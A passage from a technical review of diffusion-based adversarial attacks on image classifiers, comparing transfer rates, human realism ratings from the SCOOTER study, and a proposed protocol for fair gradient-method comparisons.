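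The negative term is surprising, because the stripped-down APA has a looser limit than ACA and a higher success rate on the substitute model (96.8% versus 88.3%). LoRA fine-tuning may explain the negative term, since it makes the picture change less for the same change to the latent, and smaller visible changes would probably transfer less well. Similarity scores for the stripped-down version would test this, but nobody has published them.

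Diff-PGD's rank in such a comparison depends on which classifiers the testers attack. Jiang and colleagues added momentum to Diff-PGD because ACA and APA both use it. This was a sensible correction, since momentum had markedly improved transfer in Chen and colleagues' ablation of ACA. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, this version of Diff-PGD and ACA had similar overall transfer rates, 57.5% and 59.5%. Diff-PGD led on the five convolutional targets, 69.0% to 63.0%, while ACA led on the four transformers, 55.2% to 43.2%. Replacing one transformer with another convolutional network could reverse the overall order.

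The choice of substitute, the classifier used to make the adversarial images, matters even more. For DiffAttack (Chen), Chen and colleagues report the accuracy that other classifiers keep on these images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With the same settings, that accuracy was 22.2% for images made on ConvNeXt and 65.4% for images made on Inception-v3. This 43-point difference is larger than any effect of the gradient in the published comparisons of latent attacks.

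Image similarity has a comparable effect. When Chen and colleagues removed the parts of DiffAttack (Chen) that preserve the image's structure, without changing how the gradient was computed, the accuracy of unseen classifiers fell from 38.2% to 25.5% with VGG-19 as the substitute, and FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. The 12.7-point gain in attack strength equals the gain from APA-SG to APA-GC on ResNet-50.

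Similarity scores from different papers are no easier to combine than run times. Jiang and colleagues report LPIPS scores of 0.37 for ACA and 0.40 for NCF, so ACA appears slightly more faithful. *SCA* reports 0.597 for ACA and 0.319 for NCF, which makes NCF far more faithful. The two papers may have used different LPIPS versions, image sizes or substitute models.

### Does the image still show the original class?

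ACA, APA and DiffAttack (Chen) count an attack as successful when the classifier's prediction differs from the original label, even if the picture shows something else after the attack and the new prediction is correct. Attacks that change pixels within tight limits rarely have this problem, but attacks that regenerate the picture can.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, make the missing condition explicit. Under their definition, an altered image is adversarial only if people would still give it the original label, the classifier gives another, and people find it about as real-looking as unaltered images. They also require the classifier to have labelled the original correctly. With $h(x')$ for the label most people give the altered image $x'$, the rate that satisfies the label conditions is

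$$\text{valid success} = \Pr\big[\,f(x')\neq y \ \text{ and } \ h(x')=y\,\big],$$

measured over originals that the classifier got right. If an attack changes the classifier's label on 60% of images, and people no longer see the original class in a fifth of those, valid success is 48%.

Fazlija and colleagues tested the realism condition. They recruited 346 people online, between 50 and 74 for each of six attacks. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without knowing which were which. An attack passed if the average ratings for real and altered photographs were statistically equivalent, with a tolerance of 0.2. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks.

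| Attack | Success on the classifier (%) | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (Chen) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed, each with a gap more than five times the tolerance. The diffusion attack AdvPP had the smallest gap but hardly ever fooled the classifier, while the attack with the highest success rate was the easiest to notice. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success and imperceptibility are uncorrelated. In their table, though, the more successful attacks tend to have larger gaps (the rank correlation is 0.71). This is consistent with a trade-off, but six attacks are too few to settle the question.

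The raters did not name the object in each picture, so the study does not measure how often an attack changes the true class. An image can look edited and still clearly show a lizard. But Fazlija and colleagues observe that ACA's outputs are entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form. Without human labels, ACA's published success rates are only an upper limit on its rate of valid success, and the size of the gap is unknown.

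The table also shows how much a success rate depends on the classifier. In white-box attacks, ACA succeeded on 42.8% of images here and on 88.3% with an ordinary ResNet-50 in its own paper, although both classifiers have the same architecture.

Automatic measures are a poor replacement for human raters. Fazlija and colleagues compared the human ratings with 15 metrics that score an altered image against its original. Even the best metric, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's judgments, and for ACA the correlation was close to zero. An overall score that combined TOPIQ with seven measures that compare whole sets of images ranked NCF best of the six attacks, although people noticed NCF most. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, detected most of the colour attacks but on average rated AdvPP's images as real. Newer models may do better.

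A full study with 50 raters costs about £215, which is little compared with the cost of computing time for a large attack experiment. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports a smaller study, in which eight people judged 50 images per method as original or modified. With so few raters, one person who is unusually inclined to call images modified can noticeably shift the result.

### A protocol for comparing gradients

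The experiment proposed earlier for APA, which varies the gradient and the number of steps separately, can also be used for other attacks. It keeps the prompts, generator, mapping to latents, loss, momentum and substitute fixed, and includes only photographs that every classifier labels correctly before the attack.

Each method should get the same amount of computation, not the same number of iterations. With a budget of 1,000 units per image, and no classifier-free guidance, four versions of one attack could run for very different lengths:

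| Gradient | Steps | Iterations for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 50 | 20 |
| Skip | 10 | 100 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 50 | 5–6 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 10 | 25–33 |

Comparing rows with the same number of sampler steps shows the effect of the gradient method. Rows that share a gradient method show the effect of the number of steps, provided the samplers start from the same noise level.

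The step size needs tuning separately for each row, on photographs that the testers leave out of the results, because a single step size would put some of the four rows at a disadvantage. With APA's step of 0.04, five iterations can move a coordinate by at most 0.2, while 100 iterations can reach any reasonable limit.

The ranking of the methods may depend on when the attack stops, so testers should save the image after every iteration and plot white-box and transfer success against units used. For example, a skip gradient might lead at 200 units and an exact gradient at 1,000, and both results would be useful. The attack has to continue after the substitute's first mistake, because transfer may still be improving. Testers should report one-off work such as mapping and fine-tuning separately, along with peak memory and the time per image on one named card with a batch size of one.

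Success rates are comparable only when the methods' adversarial images are equally similar to the originals. Testers can run each method with several limits on how far the latent may change and plot transfer success rate against LPIPS, using the same LPIPS version and image size throughout. If one method's curve is higher at every LPIPS value, its lead does not come from making larger visible changes. LPIPS may miss changes that people notice, so raters should then score a sample of images from each method for realism, as in *SCOOTER*.

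With 1,000 photographs and success rates near 60%, the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Running every method on the same photographs and comparing the results photograph by photograph usually reduces this error. If one of the targets is a random defence, the testers should decide how to score it before they see any results.

The last check is to show people a random sample of each method's successful images and ask them to name the main object, without seeing the original or the classifier's answer. If people recognize the original class in about 80% of 200 images per method, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Multiplying that share by the measured success rate gives the valid success rate.
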